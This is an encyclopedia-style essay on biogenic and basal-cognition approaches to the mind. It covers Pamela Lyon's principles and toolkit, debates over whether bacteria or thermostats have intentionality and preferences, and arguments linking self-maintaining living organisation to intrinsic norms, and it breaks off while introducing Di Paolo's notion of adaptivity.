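# Biogenic approaches to cognition: do intentionality and preference arise from self-maintaining living organisation?

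## The question and the terms it needs

Biogenic approaches to cognition try to explain the mind by starting from what any living thing, down to a single cell, has to do to stay alive. The name comes from Pamela Lyon, a researcher at the University of Adelaide. Proponents hope to explain human thought eventually, but they do not use it as the model for other kinds of cognition. Some also make the bolder claim that being directed at things, and preferring some things to others, begins with any organisation that has to keep itself going.

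A bacterium swims towards sugar, and a thermostat switches on a heater when the room gets cold. Each detects a condition and responds in a way that tends to bring about one state of affairs rather than another. We can easily describe the bacterium as wanting food and the thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees. But is either of them directed at anything, or does either prefer anything, in its own right? Or is this only a convenient way for people to talk?

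In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended ascribing beliefs and goals to thermostats. His example turns the heat off one degree above the setting, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought the ascription legitimate because the same belief structure fits many thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms. He also said he was partly trying to provoke.

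The philosopher John Searle (1980) replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that the study of mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He openly asserts this without arguing for it. His explanation of why people naturally talk as if thermostats had beliefs is more useful. He says that tools extend their users' purposes, and that people attribute their own directedness to the tool, as when they treat the householder's goal as the thermostat's.

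Nobody set the bacterium's target in that way. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, describe how *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, senses the chemicals around it, compares their present levels with those a moment before, and uses the difference to steer towards food. A bacterium that reliably swam away from food would tend to starve, whereas a miswired thermostat would chill the house without harming itself. Biogenic theorists consider this contrast very important. Searle would not, because he lists the stomach and the liver, which are living tissue, alongside the thermostat as things that have no beliefs.

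*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a response to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, draws the line elsewhere, contrasting the thermostat with an animal looking for food. The animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. Describing it as wanting food therefore picks out a pattern that a chemical description would miss. A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient might do no better than a thermostat on this test, if one mechanism turns out to explain everything it does.

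### Aboutness and representation

In philosophy, intentionality means being about something or directed at it. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and offers the image of a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. The target of a thought or feeling need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who is fictional, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists. Brentano held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does.

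"Intentionality" looks like "intention" but covers more. An intention is one kind of mental state, the kind that leads to action. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds also have intentionality, and a belief about dinosaurs has it even if nobody plans to act on that belief. Asking whether a bacterium has intentionality is therefore different from asking whether it swims on purpose.

Much of the literature treats intentionality and mental representation as the same thing. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, distinguishes them. He proposes that whole organisms or agents are directed at things, while their mental states and the underlying mechanisms represent. A simple creature could then be directed at something in its surroundings without having any inner state that stands for it. Schlicht suggests that such a creature could be directed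 only at things that exist, and that thinking about centaurs requires mental representation.

This makes it easier to argue that the bacterium has intentionality, but if the bacterium can be directed only at things that are actually there, its directedness lacks the feature that puzzled Brentano.

Representation also has to mean more than carrying information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and clouds indicate rain, but a cloud that passes without raining has not misrepresented anything. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, notes that theories built on such natural regularities have had great trouble accounting for misrepresentation. As a working definition, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it.

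### Preference, cognition and feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective because the ranking belongs to some agent. The logic of preference adds the formal condition that if A prefers X to Y, then A does not prefer Y to X. Many theorists also require transitivity, meaning that if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z.

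These conditions don't help much with the present question. An observer can write down a consistent ordering for McCarthy's thermostat, with "OK" above both "too cold" and "too hot", but that doesn't show that the ordering is the thermostat's own.

Economists have also disagreed about what a preference is. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. By that definition, it is fairly easy to credit a bacterium with preferences, provided that swimming one way and not another counts as choosing. Most economists did not follow Samuelson, and many still understand preferences as mental evaluations, which is a far harder standard for a single cell to meet. Biogenic theorists are most interested in an intermediate possibility, that a preference is a disposition to seek one condition over another because of the system's own needs.

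"Cognition" has a broad and a narrow sense, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them. Lyon and Cheng adopt the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's broad definition, on which cognition includes every process of acquiring, storing and using information from the environment. A digital thermostat that logs the room temperature nearly qualifies. But Lyon and Cheng also endorse Lyon's expansion of the definition, which excludes the thermostat but still covers every organism, because it ties cognition to an organism's existential needs, the most basic being survival, growth and reproduction.

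Narrower senses of "cognition" add further requirements. Schlicht considers the option of reserving the word for intentionality that involves mental representation, so that a bacterium could be directed at its food without being cognitive. He objects to the broadest usage on practical grounds. If all and only living things are cognitive, the word no longer picks out what cognitive scientists study, and the definition rules out artificial intelligence. Others require a nervous system, which Lyon and Cheng regard as a dogma inherited from Lamarck.

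Applying these terms to an organism leaves open whether it is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience. Cognitive scientists commonly assume that they can explain intentionality and representation without explaining consciousness, but some philosophers hold that conscious experience is the source of all intentionality. Bacteria respond differently to what helps and what harms them, but Evan Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2022) finds a gap between responding to value in this way and feeling anything good or bad. This concession carries some weight because Thompson is sympathetic to the idea that life and mind are continuous. He also finds the case for limiting sentience to animals inconclusive.

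### What living organisation is, physically

A living cell is an open system far from thermodynamic equilibrium. "Open" means that matter and energy cross its boundary. At equilibrium, everything that can even out has done so. Hot coffee has cooled to room temperature, ink has spread through water, and no chemical reaction runs faster in one direction than in the other. A cell at equilibrium is dead, so a living cell stays away from it by keeping salt concentrations different on the two sides of its membrane and by replacing large molecules as they break down.

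Under the second law of thermodynamics, the cell's chemistry produces entropy, loosely a measure of disorder, at some positive rate σ. If J is the net rate at which entropy leaves the cell, the cell's total entropy S changes as dS/dt = σ − J. To hold steady, the cell has to export entropy as fast as it produces it, which it does by taking in food and giving off heat and waste. If this exchange stops, the differences that the cell depends on gradually disappear.

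A candle flame is also an open system far from equilibrium, so this description doesn't yet pick out life. A cell goes further and manufactures its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together; the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis. The thermostat differs from both the flame and the cell. It uses a little power, but its metal and plastic don't depend on its activity, and it can sit in a drawer for ten years and then work. (Freezing can preserve a bacterium for years as well, but only by stopping nearly everything it does.)

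Organisms maintain themselves partly by homeostasis, which means correcting deviations to keep vital conditions within limits. When a person overheats, for example, they sweat, and the evaporation cools the body. Allostasis is a change made before a need arises, as when a runner's heart speeds up before the starting gun. (Lyon and Cheng instead use "allostasis" for the wear and tear that repeated stress leaves on the body.) Anticipatory allostasis matters for intentionality because the body is preparing for something that has not happened yet.

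Thermostats are the standard illustration of homeostasis. They correct errors as organisms do, but organisms do so to stay alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose work Schlicht draws on, ties value to need and need to life, since an organism dies if its chemistry leaves a certain range. A thermostat does not depend on the room's temperature in this way.

### Three claims about life and mind

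Writers who connect life with mind may be making any of three claims:

- Life is needed for mind. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith formulated a version of this in 1994: anything with a mind is alive, though not everything alive has a mind. One non-living thing with a mind would refute it.
- Life is enough for mind. Matthew Sims, a philosopher who works on biogenic approaches, puts it as "where there is life there is mind". One mindless organism would refute it.
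- Life is the best place to begin studying mind. Godfrey-Smith's version is that understanding the mind requires understanding its role within whole living systems. No single counterexample could sink this claim, and the fair test is whether the research it inspires is any good.

In *Life–Mind Continuity*, Sebastian Sander Oest shows how easy it is to confuse these and how freely theorists combine them. Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo see a deep continuity between life and mind, but hold that life is not enough for cognition, which also requires a nervous system. Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston also defend a strong form of continuity, but deny that a mind has to be alive. Fred Keijzer uses life to mark out a field for empirical research and leaves the concept of cognition open to revision as findings come in.

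Continuity between life and mind does not by itself imply that only living things can have minds. If mind is an enriched version of the organisation found in all living things, then anything that thinks must have, as Godfrey-Smith put it in 1994, "a lot of what it takes to be alive". Oest points out that something could have a lot of what it takes without having all of it. If the shared features are necessary for life but not sufficient, a machine could have all of them, and have a mind, without being alive. Godfrey-Smith later clarified that he had meant a stronger claim, that anything with a mind must be alive.

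A discovery that bacteria remember or decide supports the view that life is enough for mind, or at least removes one objection to it, but it is not evidence that machines cannot have minds.

### From microbes to computers and back

The idea that microbes have something like minds is older than cognitive science. Lyon and Cheng date the serious study of microbial behaviour to the decades after Darwin, with work by Max Verworn and Alfred Binet around 1889 and by the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, whose *Contributions to the Study of the Lower Organisms* appeared in 1904. Many of these scientists, though not all, thought they were studying cognition. Margaret Washburn opened an influential textbook of comparative psychology with the amoeba. Behaviourism and the limits of the microscopes of the day then ended this research within psychology.

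When American researchers returned to the study of cognition in the second half of the twentieth century, they used the computer as their model. In this view, thinking is the rule-based manipulation of internal symbols that takes place between sensory input and movement, and biology has little to contribute to explaining it. Julius Adler began the systematic study of how bacteria steer by chemicals in the late 1960s, and discoveries came quickly in the 1970s, but cognitive scientists paid almost no attention. In 1980 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed bacteria as models for studying behaviour, and even for studying neurons, but researchers did not take up the proposal.

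Meanwhile, dissent had been building, some of it close to computing itself. Maturana wrote his "Biology of cognition" in 1970 as a report for a computer laboratory in Illinois. In 1986 Terry Winograd, a leading designer of language-understanding programs, and Fernando Flores proposed a new foundation for computer design based on Maturana and Varela's theory. Randall Beer argued in 1990 that intelligence is essentially animals' ability to cope with a changing world, and that human reasoning is a special elaboration of it. Lyon and Cheng give most credit to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks argued that artificial intelligence had run into trouble because it relied on internal representations, and that most of evolutionary time had gone into the harder problem of moving and reacting in a real environment. Because he worked at the Massachusetts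 Institute of Technology, a leading center of the computer model, his critics could not easily dismiss him.

*The Embodied Mind*, by Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, followed in the same year, and by the end of the decade work on bodies, animals and environments had become an ordinary part of cognitive science. Lyon has a stake in this history, and a defender of the computer model might describe its middle period more favourably. Some researchers returned to biology without giving up representations. In 1990 the psychologist Randy Gallistel drew on many findings about animals, from insects to humans, to argue that they compute with representations of space, time and number.

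Cognition researchers took longer to return to microbes than to animals. Lyon published "The biogenic approach to cognition" in 2006. In June 2018, she and Keijzer brought biologists and philosophers together at a workshop in Klosterneuburg, Austria, and the name "basal cognition" for this research came out of that meeting.

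## Lyon's biogenic approach: starting from biology instead of from the human mind

In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), Lyon complained that half a century of cognitive science had produced a great deal of data but no agreement about what cognition is or does. Researchers had once hoped to leave those questions until they had collected the data. Lyon thought it was time to tackle them and proposed a different starting point.

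Lyon argued that most researchers take human cognition as their model and work down from it to a more general concept. She called this the anthropogenic approach. In the biogenic approach, researchers start with the facts of biology and work up to the human case, treating psychological questions as if they were biological ones. The word "biogenic" comes from geology, where limestone is called biogenic because it formed from material that was once part of living things.

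For example, a researcher who studies memory by starting from humans might note that people can recall a childhood holiday at will, and then look for animals that do something similar. One who starts from biology might ask why an organism would need to retain anything about its past, and then look for the simplest organism that does.

### A choice of where to begin

Lyon and Keijzer (2007) stress in *The Human Stain* that the distinction concerns method. Choosing a starting point doesn't commit anyone to a view about which things have minds. Someone who starts from humans could still conclude that everything has a mind, or that some computers do.

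A theory can include a lot of biology and still not be biogenic. If a philosopher assumes that cognition requires beliefs and desires, and then explains in detail how brains produce them and why they evolved, Lyon and Keijzer would call the theory embodied but not biogenic, because its central concepts come from the way people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. A biogenic theorist would first work out what cognition does for organisms in general, and then ask how beliefs and desires arise.

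Lyon and Keijzer find both starting points long before modern science. Descartes began with the human mind and studied it by introspection, whereas Aristotle complained that earlier inquirers had confined themselves to the human case. Both starting points also appear in early scientific psychology. Wilhelm Wundt built his psychology on people's reports of their own sensations. William James also drew on his own experience, and is best known for describing the human stream of consciousness, but he took his criterion of mind from zoology: "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". That makes him biogenic in Lyon and Keijzer's sense.

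There is a good case for starting with humans, as Lyon and Keijzer acknowledge. Humans are the only creatures that everyone agrees have cognition. People also invented words such as "perception" and "memory" to describe their own experience, so anyone who finds memory in another species has presumably noticed a resemblance to the human kind. Lyon objects to using the human case as the benchmark for everything else, but doesn't want to abandon research that starts with humans. Lyon and Opie (2007) hold that a full account of cognition needs both this approach and the biogenic one.

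### The complaint against cognitivism

The "stain" in Lyon and Keijzer's title is a laboratory dye. Bacteriologists sort bacteria by whether they retain a violet dye called the Gram stain, and once took the two groups to be a major division of nature. The dye reveals a difference in cell walls, but bacteria in the two groups exchange genes and coordinate their behaviour. Lyon and Keijzer argue that starting from humans similarly makes reasoning and language stand out and obscures more basic abilities, such as using the senses to guide movement.

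Lyon and Keijzer's main target is strong cognitivism, the computer model of thinking described in the previous section. They use its history to argue that it starts from the human mind, even though cognitivists usually say that the material doesn't matter and that a Martian or a machine could think. Alan Turing modelled his abstract machine on the people, then called "computers", who did long calculations by following set procedures. Researchers tried out early artificial intelligence programs on human tasks such as playing chess, understanding stories and ordering food in a restaurant. Noam Chomsky's work on how children learn language then supplied much of the theory.

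This shows where the ideas came from, but an idea with a human origin may still apply widely. Lyon and Keijzer concede this about Claude Shannon's theory of information, which he developed for telephones and other human communication systems but is now used throughout biology. Gallistel's work on insect navigation suggests that the same could be true of computation.

They also blame the human starting point for two old mistakes. One is dualism, the belief that mind and matter are different kinds of stuff. Three-year-olds already draw a fairly sharp line between mental and physical things, so a theorist who begins with human intuition may slip into dualism without noticing. The other is the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head who looks at mental pictures and decides what to do. Introspection encourages this idea because it feels as though someone inside is watching. Both explanations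 are plausible, but they are mainly objections to introspection. A psychologist who times people's responses or scans their brains also starts from the human case, but has no particular need to assume a homunculus.

Lyon and Keijzer's strongest criticism is that after 150 years of scientific psychology, researchers still could not agree on which creatures have cognition. Biogenic theorists disagree about this too. Maturana and Varela held that living is a form of cognition, whereas Lyon and Keijzer in 2007 wanted to distinguish the two.

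### Two bodies of theory

Lyon found that existing biogenic explanations clustered around two frameworks. The first treats organisms as self-organising complex systems, whose order arises from interactions among their parts without outside direction. It builds on the physics of open systems described in the previous section. Lyon was particularly interested in James Barham's observation that organisms can use a weak flow of energy from a distant source to detect a strong source of energy before they reach it. The smell of food, for example, contains almost no energy but can lead an animal to a meal, whereas a candle flame has no comparable way of finding more wax.

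The second framework is Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. Lyon took from it the idea that an organism's own structure determines how it responds to events. Some versions of the theory go further and treat the surroundings as merely triggering changes in the organism. Lyon had "niggling doubts" about this. If a shark eats a fish, she wrote, the fish dies because its self-production stops, but surely the shark is more than a trigger. Her doubt matters for intentionality, because an organism directed at something in its surroundings must be connected to that thing by more than being triggered by it.

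Lyon and Keijzer set out how a theorist might get from these facts about organisms to something like cognition:

- An organism has to take in matter and energy to stay alive, so it has to deal with particular features of its surroundings.
- Those surroundings keep changing, so it has to adjust its own structure or the way it deals with them.
- Anything that prompts such an adjustment gives the organism information.
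- To tell that something has changed, the organism has to compare the present with the past, which takes memory.
- Some changes help it and others harm it, so it responds to them as attractive, aversive or neutral.

The argument is strongest for organisms whose surroundings change a lot. Some bacteria live in fairly stable conditions and presumably need less memory than bacteria that have to find their food.

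### The ten principles

Lyon inferred ten principles from the two frameworks and called them the "family traits" of biogenic theories. *Slime mould* (Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues, 2017) lists all ten and matches each to the behaviour of *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei that can grow to tens of centimetres across. Several of the examples below come from that list.

1. Continuity: complex cognitive abilities evolved from simpler ones, although new abilities can appear along the way. Bacteria relay signals inside the cell by attaching and removing small chemical groups such as phosphate, and human neurons do much the same when they respond to serotonin or dopamine.
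2. Control: cognition directly or indirectly affects the physical and chemical processes that make up the organism. Some bacteria respond to starvation by turning into spores, which changes the state of the whole cell.
3. Interaction: cognition helps an organism to enter into two-way causal relations with its surroundings, through which it gets the matter and energy it needs. The slime mould grows a network of tubes connecting scattered pieces of food, and the food supports the network.
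4. Normativity: the organism more or less continuously assesses what it needs, what its circumstances offer and whether what it is doing is working. A bacterium swimming towards sugar tends to change direction sooner if the sugar starts to thin out.
5. Memory: cognition requires keeping information for some length of time, however short. The slime mould leaves a trail behind it, which it uses as a record of where it has been.
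6. Selectivity: an organism can deal profitably with only some features of its surroundings, so it has to tell some states of affairs from others. People see visible light but not the radio waves passing through the same room.
7. Valence: different features have different degrees of positive or negative importance for the organism, depending on its needs and experience. The slime mould may put up with worse conditions to reach richer food.
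8. Anticipation: cognition is oriented towards what will happen next. After several regularly spaced spells of bad conditions, a slime mould can react at the time when the next one is due.
9. Randomness reduction: cognition helps organisms to limit the effects of chance disturbances. Bacteria can adjust their senses to pick out a signal from background noise, which makes them less likely to respond to a meaningless fluctuation.
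10. Interdependence: cognition shares so much of its biochemistry with other functions that where to draw the line depends largely on what a researcher wants to explain. The human immune system, for instance, takes part in normal memory and learning.

The slime mould evidence supports some of these better than others. Vallverdú and colleagues use the experiment with regularly spaced events as evidence for control, memory and anticipation. For continuity, they cite similarities between the slime mould's tubulin, a protein that helps give cells their shape, and that of mammals. These similarities are good evidence that the protein has a long history, but they provide little evidence about cognition, because cells that nobody calls cognitive also need tubulin.

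Lyon soon expanded the list to 17 principles in her doctoral thesis, *The agent in the organism* (2006). One of the added themes is that an organism distinguishes what belongs inside its boundary from what does not. But the ten principles in the 2006 paper leave out intentionality, as Sims pointed out in 2021. The closest are normativity and valence, and Lyon states both in evaluative language, saying that the organism "assesses" its needs and that things have "importance" for it. A sceptic could accept every fact behind these two principles but describe them without evaluative language, as feedback mechanisms that tend to keep the cell alive.

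### The definition and the toolkit

In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) defined biological cognition as all the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with, value and interact with its environment to meet "existential goals" such as survival and reproduction.

Lyon's 2020 version, which Lyon and Cheng endorsed in 2023, differs in two small ways. The organism now interacts "productively" with features of its environment, and it does so to meet existential "needs" instead of "goals". The second change seems an improvement. A plant needs water whether or not it has aims, so referring to needs requires fewer assumptions about the organism's mind. In both versions the mechanisms are *for* meeting the organism's needs or goals, so a mechanism can fail and still be cognitive, as when a bacterium swims towards a poison that resembles food.

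Lyon's 2015 paper also divides cognition into a "toolkit" of eight capacities, all of which she finds in well-studied bacteria. Four of them have roughly their everyday meanings. Sensing is recognising features of the surroundings that matter to the organism's existence. Memory is retaining information about the past and adjusting the senses accordingly. Learning is changing behaviour based on experience, so as to respond faster. Anticipation is using an early sign to predict what is likely to happen next.

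The other four are broader than the everyday words suggest. Valence is assigning a value to the sum of information about the surroundings, given the organism's present state. Behaviour includes changes to the organism's own structure or functioning, so a bacterium turning into a spore counts as behaving even if it doesn't move. Communication is any beneficial interaction with members of the same species, including starting collective action. Decision making means combining information from several sources. A thermostat that averaged the readings from two rooms would do this, and it is excluded only because decision making must also be tied to an organism's needs.

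Lyon is well aware that these words have more demanding meanings too. She sets out broad, biological senses of thirteen terms beside narrow senses drawn from the human case. Four of them bear directly on preference and directedness:

| Term | Broad, biological sense | Narrow, human sense |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Attraction, repulsion or neutrality | The same response, plus a cognitive appraisal that something is good or not good |
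| Motivation | Striving towards implicit goals that arise from the conditions of existence | Behaviour driven by a goal that is explicit to the agent |
| Normativity | Detecting errors and correcting behaviour | Assigning value on the basis of experience, motivational state or convention |
| Intentionality | Directedness toward an object | Beliefs and desires |

Motivation in the broad sense depends on the organism having to stay alive, so a thermostat has none. Normativity in the broad sense has no such condition, so a thermostat, which detects and corrects errors, qualifies. Normativity therefore distinguishes organisms from thermostats only if errors are defined by what the organism needs to stay alive.

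Intentionality has the widest gap between its two senses, being directed toward an object and having beliefs and desires. Many abilities could lie between them, such as an animal's ability to keep looking for food it can no longer smell. Sims's continuum, described in a later section, is an attempt to fill that gap. The eight-part toolkit also omits intentionality, motivation and normativity, so researchers who find all eight capacities in a bacterium still have to argue that it is directed at anything in the philosophical sense.

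Lyon writes that what bacteria do is cognitive and doesn't just look it, then corrects herself to say that, more accurately, scientists typically consider it cognitive when they study it in animals more like us. The corrected claim is easier to defend, and it has some force as a call for scientists to judge bacteria and animals consistently. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, hunts in groups, and its cells gather into elaborate fruiting bodies when food runs out. Lyon considers this behaviour arguably more complex than that of most sponges and of some worms with simple nervous systems. A scientist who considers such a worm cognitive but not the bacterium should be able to say why. However, the scientist could also be consistent by concluding that neither is cognitive.

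### From an approach to a research programme

Lyon used the phrase "basal cognition" in a short slide presentation at the end of the 2018 workshop in Klosterneuburg. The biologist Michael Levin used it in a paper the following year, and in March 2021 the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* devoted two theme issues to it. The first was mainly about single-celled organisms, and the second covered plants and animals, with and without nervous systems. In the introduction, *Reframing cognition* (2021), Lyon, Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Levin presented the toolkit as a set of capacities that can be studied more or less independently. A microbiologist can therefore study memory in a bacterium without first deciding what cognition is.

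Lyon and Cheng describe basal cognition as "a method, not a kind of cognition". Researchers study a capacity in the simplest organism that has it, extract principles, and then test those principles on more complex organisms. "Basal" refers to the organisms they study first, which belong to the older branches of the tree of life. It doesn't mean bacteria have a special, lesser sort of memory called basal memory.

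Any test of the biogenic principles on more complex organisms must be one they could fail, and Lyon and Cheng say the aim is to identify discontinuities as well as continuities. Researchers also have to determine by experiment what an organism can do. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, sees this commitment to testable hypotheses as the programme's great strength, but warns that experimenters can easily test the wrong thing.

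One example is *Stentor roeselii*, a single-celled pond dweller. In 1902, Jennings repeatedly exposed it to toxic carmine powder. It tried increasingly effective ways of avoiding the powder until it detached and swam off. In 2019, a team replicated the finding with plastic beads in a toxic solution. Neither the powder nor the beads occur in *Stentor*'s natural habitat, so the experiments don't show what normally triggers the behaviour.

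Sims recommends first finding out how the organism lives, and then building a few important features of its surroundings into the experiment. To test whether a plant can anticipate attack, for example, a researcher could identify a soil chemical that reliably accompanies the plant's enemies, and check whether the plant makes more defence hormones when it detects the chemical but before anything has bitten it. Experiments on potato plants have supported a hypothesis of this kind. The plants prepared their defences in response to chemicals from nearby Colorado beetles infected with parasitic worms. Sims adds that interpreting such a result as cognition takes a further, theoretical step.

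Lyon and Cheng hold that all life engages in cognition, because nothing can stay alive without processing some information about its surroundings or its own body. This claim comes from their definition of cognition, and the biogenic method doesn't require it. In 2007, Lyon and Keijzer used the same starting point but left open whether cognition is like respiration, which every organism needs, or more like song learning in birds, which helps only the species that have it.

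### Does tighter constraint make for a better theory?

Lyon (2006) argues that the biogenic approach is better because facts constrain it more tightly. A theorist who regards the mind as a kind of software can ignore what bodies are made of, but a biogenic theorist has to identify a material mechanism, explain what it contributes to the organism's life, and show how it could have evolved from something simpler. A biogenic theory can therefore be wrong in more ways, which makes it more informative if it survives testing.

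This criticism seems right about the cognitivism of the 1970s, but human-centred research in general is more constrained. A theory of human memory, for example, has to fit the mistakes people make, how long they take to answer and the effects of brain injuries. Lyon and Keijzer themselves acknowledge that Wundt's experiments on people yielded general laws, many of which also apply to other animals.

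Constraints are also useful only if they rule out something that somebody believes. Hardly anyone denies that organisms evolved or need energy. Both supporters and opponents of mental representations could accept all ten of Lyon's principles. Lyon and Keijzer even count it as an advantage that the options for theorising "remain wide open", which is hard to reconcile with praising the approach for how much it constrains.

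The constraints seem loose, because theorists who all start from biology have since drawn the boundary of cognition in at least three places. In 2007 Lyon and Keijzer proposed that the minimal form of cognition is sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism moves in response to what it senses and senses the results of moving. They separated this from metabolism because bacteria use different molecular pathways to steer and to process nutrients. By 2015 Lyon was writing that the line between metabolic and cognitive functions had become increasingly difficult to defend, even in humans. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) suggest that cognition might begin in networks of molecules, before there are cells. They borrow the label "cognitive biology 2.0" from a 2025 paper by Lyon, although her definition applies only to organisms.

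Biology can establish what organisms have to do, but we need a further premise to decide which of those things are cognition. Lyon often compares cognition with respiration. People began by wondering about human breath, followed the evidence, and found a chemical process that works in much the same way in all animals. The comparison is a good one, but biologists extended the word "respiration" to cells because they had found a common process underneath the different forms of breathing. To extend "memory" or "decision making" on the same grounds, they would need a comparable finding, which is still missing.

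In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) offer a closer comparison, with the study of how embryos develop. The biologist Ernst Mayr had written that looking for shared genes in distantly related animals was "quite futile". In the 1980s researchers found that flies and many other animals use related genes, the *Hox* genes, to lay out the body from head to tail. Biologists who dismiss the search for shared cognitive mechanisms in microbes could be making the same mistake as Mayr.

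Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out that the shared "toolkit" in the study of development consists of genes and other mechanisms that explain how organisms develop, whereas Lyon's toolkit consists of capacities that researchers still have to explain. Finding memory in both bacteria and humans is therefore different from finding *Hox* genes in both flies and mice. The two kinds of memory might have a common origin, they might have evolved separately to do a similar job, like the hearts of leeches and humans, or they might resemble each other only under a very general description. Some sceptics say the last of these about learning in organisms without neurons. Carrie Figdor makes a related objection to mathematical models: the same feedback equations can fit the behaviour of a microbe and an animal without showing how the two behaviours are related by evolution. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect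 the search for shared mechanisms to become a normal part of comparative research, but they doubt some proponents' prediction that it will transform cognitive science by itself.

A method can still support a theory by leading to discoveries that the theory predicts. For example, Lyon asked in 2015 whether bacteria have a relative of CaMKII, an enzyme that humans need to form memories. As far as she knew, nobody was looking for one. Researchers who take human memory as the model would have little reason to look unless they expected it to be continuous with memory in bacteria. If bacteria had such an enzyme and used it to retain information, that would be evidence that bacterial and human memory are connected.

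It would not be evidence that the bacterium prefers anything, or that its memory is about the sugar it met a moment ago. An engineer could use the same enzyme in a sensor, and the sensor's mistakes would be mistakes by the engineer's standards. To show that a bacterium makes mistakes by its own standards, biogenic theorists need an argument about the whole organism and what it has at stake.

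## How self-maintenance could give a system standards of its own

The usual argument that an organism has standards of its own starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves going. It has four steps:

1. A living system exists only through its own activity, and falls apart if that activity stops.
2. Some conditions therefore sustain the system and others destroy it.
3. So some conditions are good for the system and others are bad for it.
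4. So what the system does can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A system is precarious if it would fall apart unless it kept maintaining itself. An intrinsic norm is a standard of success or failure that comes from the system's own organisation, so it would apply even if nobody had designed the system or was watching it. The argument tries to derive intrinsic norms from precariousness. The first step, from precariousness to dependence on certain conditions, is fairly safe, because an activity that needs food and warmth will stop without them. The second step is much harder to defend, because it goes from what keeps a system in existence to what is good for it.

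### From metabolism to need

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that the parts of an organism exist for and by means of one another. He called organisms "natural purposes", but for most of his life he regarded purpose as something people have to assume when they study organisms, not a fact about nature that they could establish. Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, finds that most later biologists and philosophers treat purpose as a useful fiction that helps them discover mechanisms, while others want to show that organisms really have purposes.

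The philosopher Hans Jonas belongs to the second group. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, describe how he found purpose in metabolism, the constant exchange of matter that keeps an organism alive. A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter, and if it ever became nothing more than the matter it contained at one moment, it would be dead. Jonas thought this gives organisms both freedom and need, because they don't depend on any particular atoms but always need new ones. He concluded that even the simplest organism is concerned about its own existence and has a point of view. The facts about metabolism support the claim about need, but "concern" suggests a feeling, and Jonas needed a further argument to establish that.

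Maturana and Varela described living organisation in the early 1970s without mentioning concern. In their full definition of autopoiesis, a network of processes produces components that keep regenerating the network and make it a distinct unit in space, as a cell's membrane does.

This definition supports the first two steps of the argument, but Maturana and Varela rejected the other two. Their 1980 book calls teleonomy, or apparent purpose, "only an artifice of their description", meaning that it comes from how observers describe living systems. Huffermann illustrates this view by comparing a hurricane with a cat. On this view, the two differ in how their parts are organised, not in whether they have goals or motives.

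Varela later changed his mind. He and the biologist Andreas Weber argued in *Life after Kant*, published the year after Varela's death, that self-production is inevitably a kind of self-affirmation. They attributed two purposes to every organism. The first is to maintain its own identity. The second arises from the first and concerns the organism's surroundings, which acquire a meaning for it. Things attract or repel it according to how they affect its continued existence. In their example, sucrose is food because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive, not because of anything in the molecule itself.

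The sucrose example shows that a substance is food only in relation to an organism. But wax, too, is fuel only for something that can burn it, and few people would conclude that wax has meaning for a candle flame.

### Better and worse

Autopoiesis also has a problem with degrees. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, whereas conditions can be slightly bad or very bad for an organism. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a cell has a full energy store of 100 units and spends 5 units a minute on running itself. If the store falls to 20, the cell can no longer repair its membrane and it breaks up. Write E for the energy in the store, i for the intake per minute, c for the running cost and L for the lower limit. The store changes by i − c each minute, and when the cost exceeds the intake, the time left is

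(E − L) / (c − i).

In a poor patch, where the cell takes in 3 units a minute, a full store lasts (100 − 20) / (5 − 3) = 40 minutes. In a barren patch, with no intake, it lasts 16 minutes. After 10 minutes, the cell in the poor patch has 80 units and 30 minutes left, while the cell in the barren patch has 50 units and 6 minutes left. Both are still making their own parts and membranes, so both are fully autopoietic, and the definition does not distinguish them until one dies.

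The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a solution in 2005, arguing that an organism needs adaptivity as well as autopoiesis. An adaptive system can detect whether it is drifting towards or away from the limits of its survival, and it acts to reverse any drift towards them.

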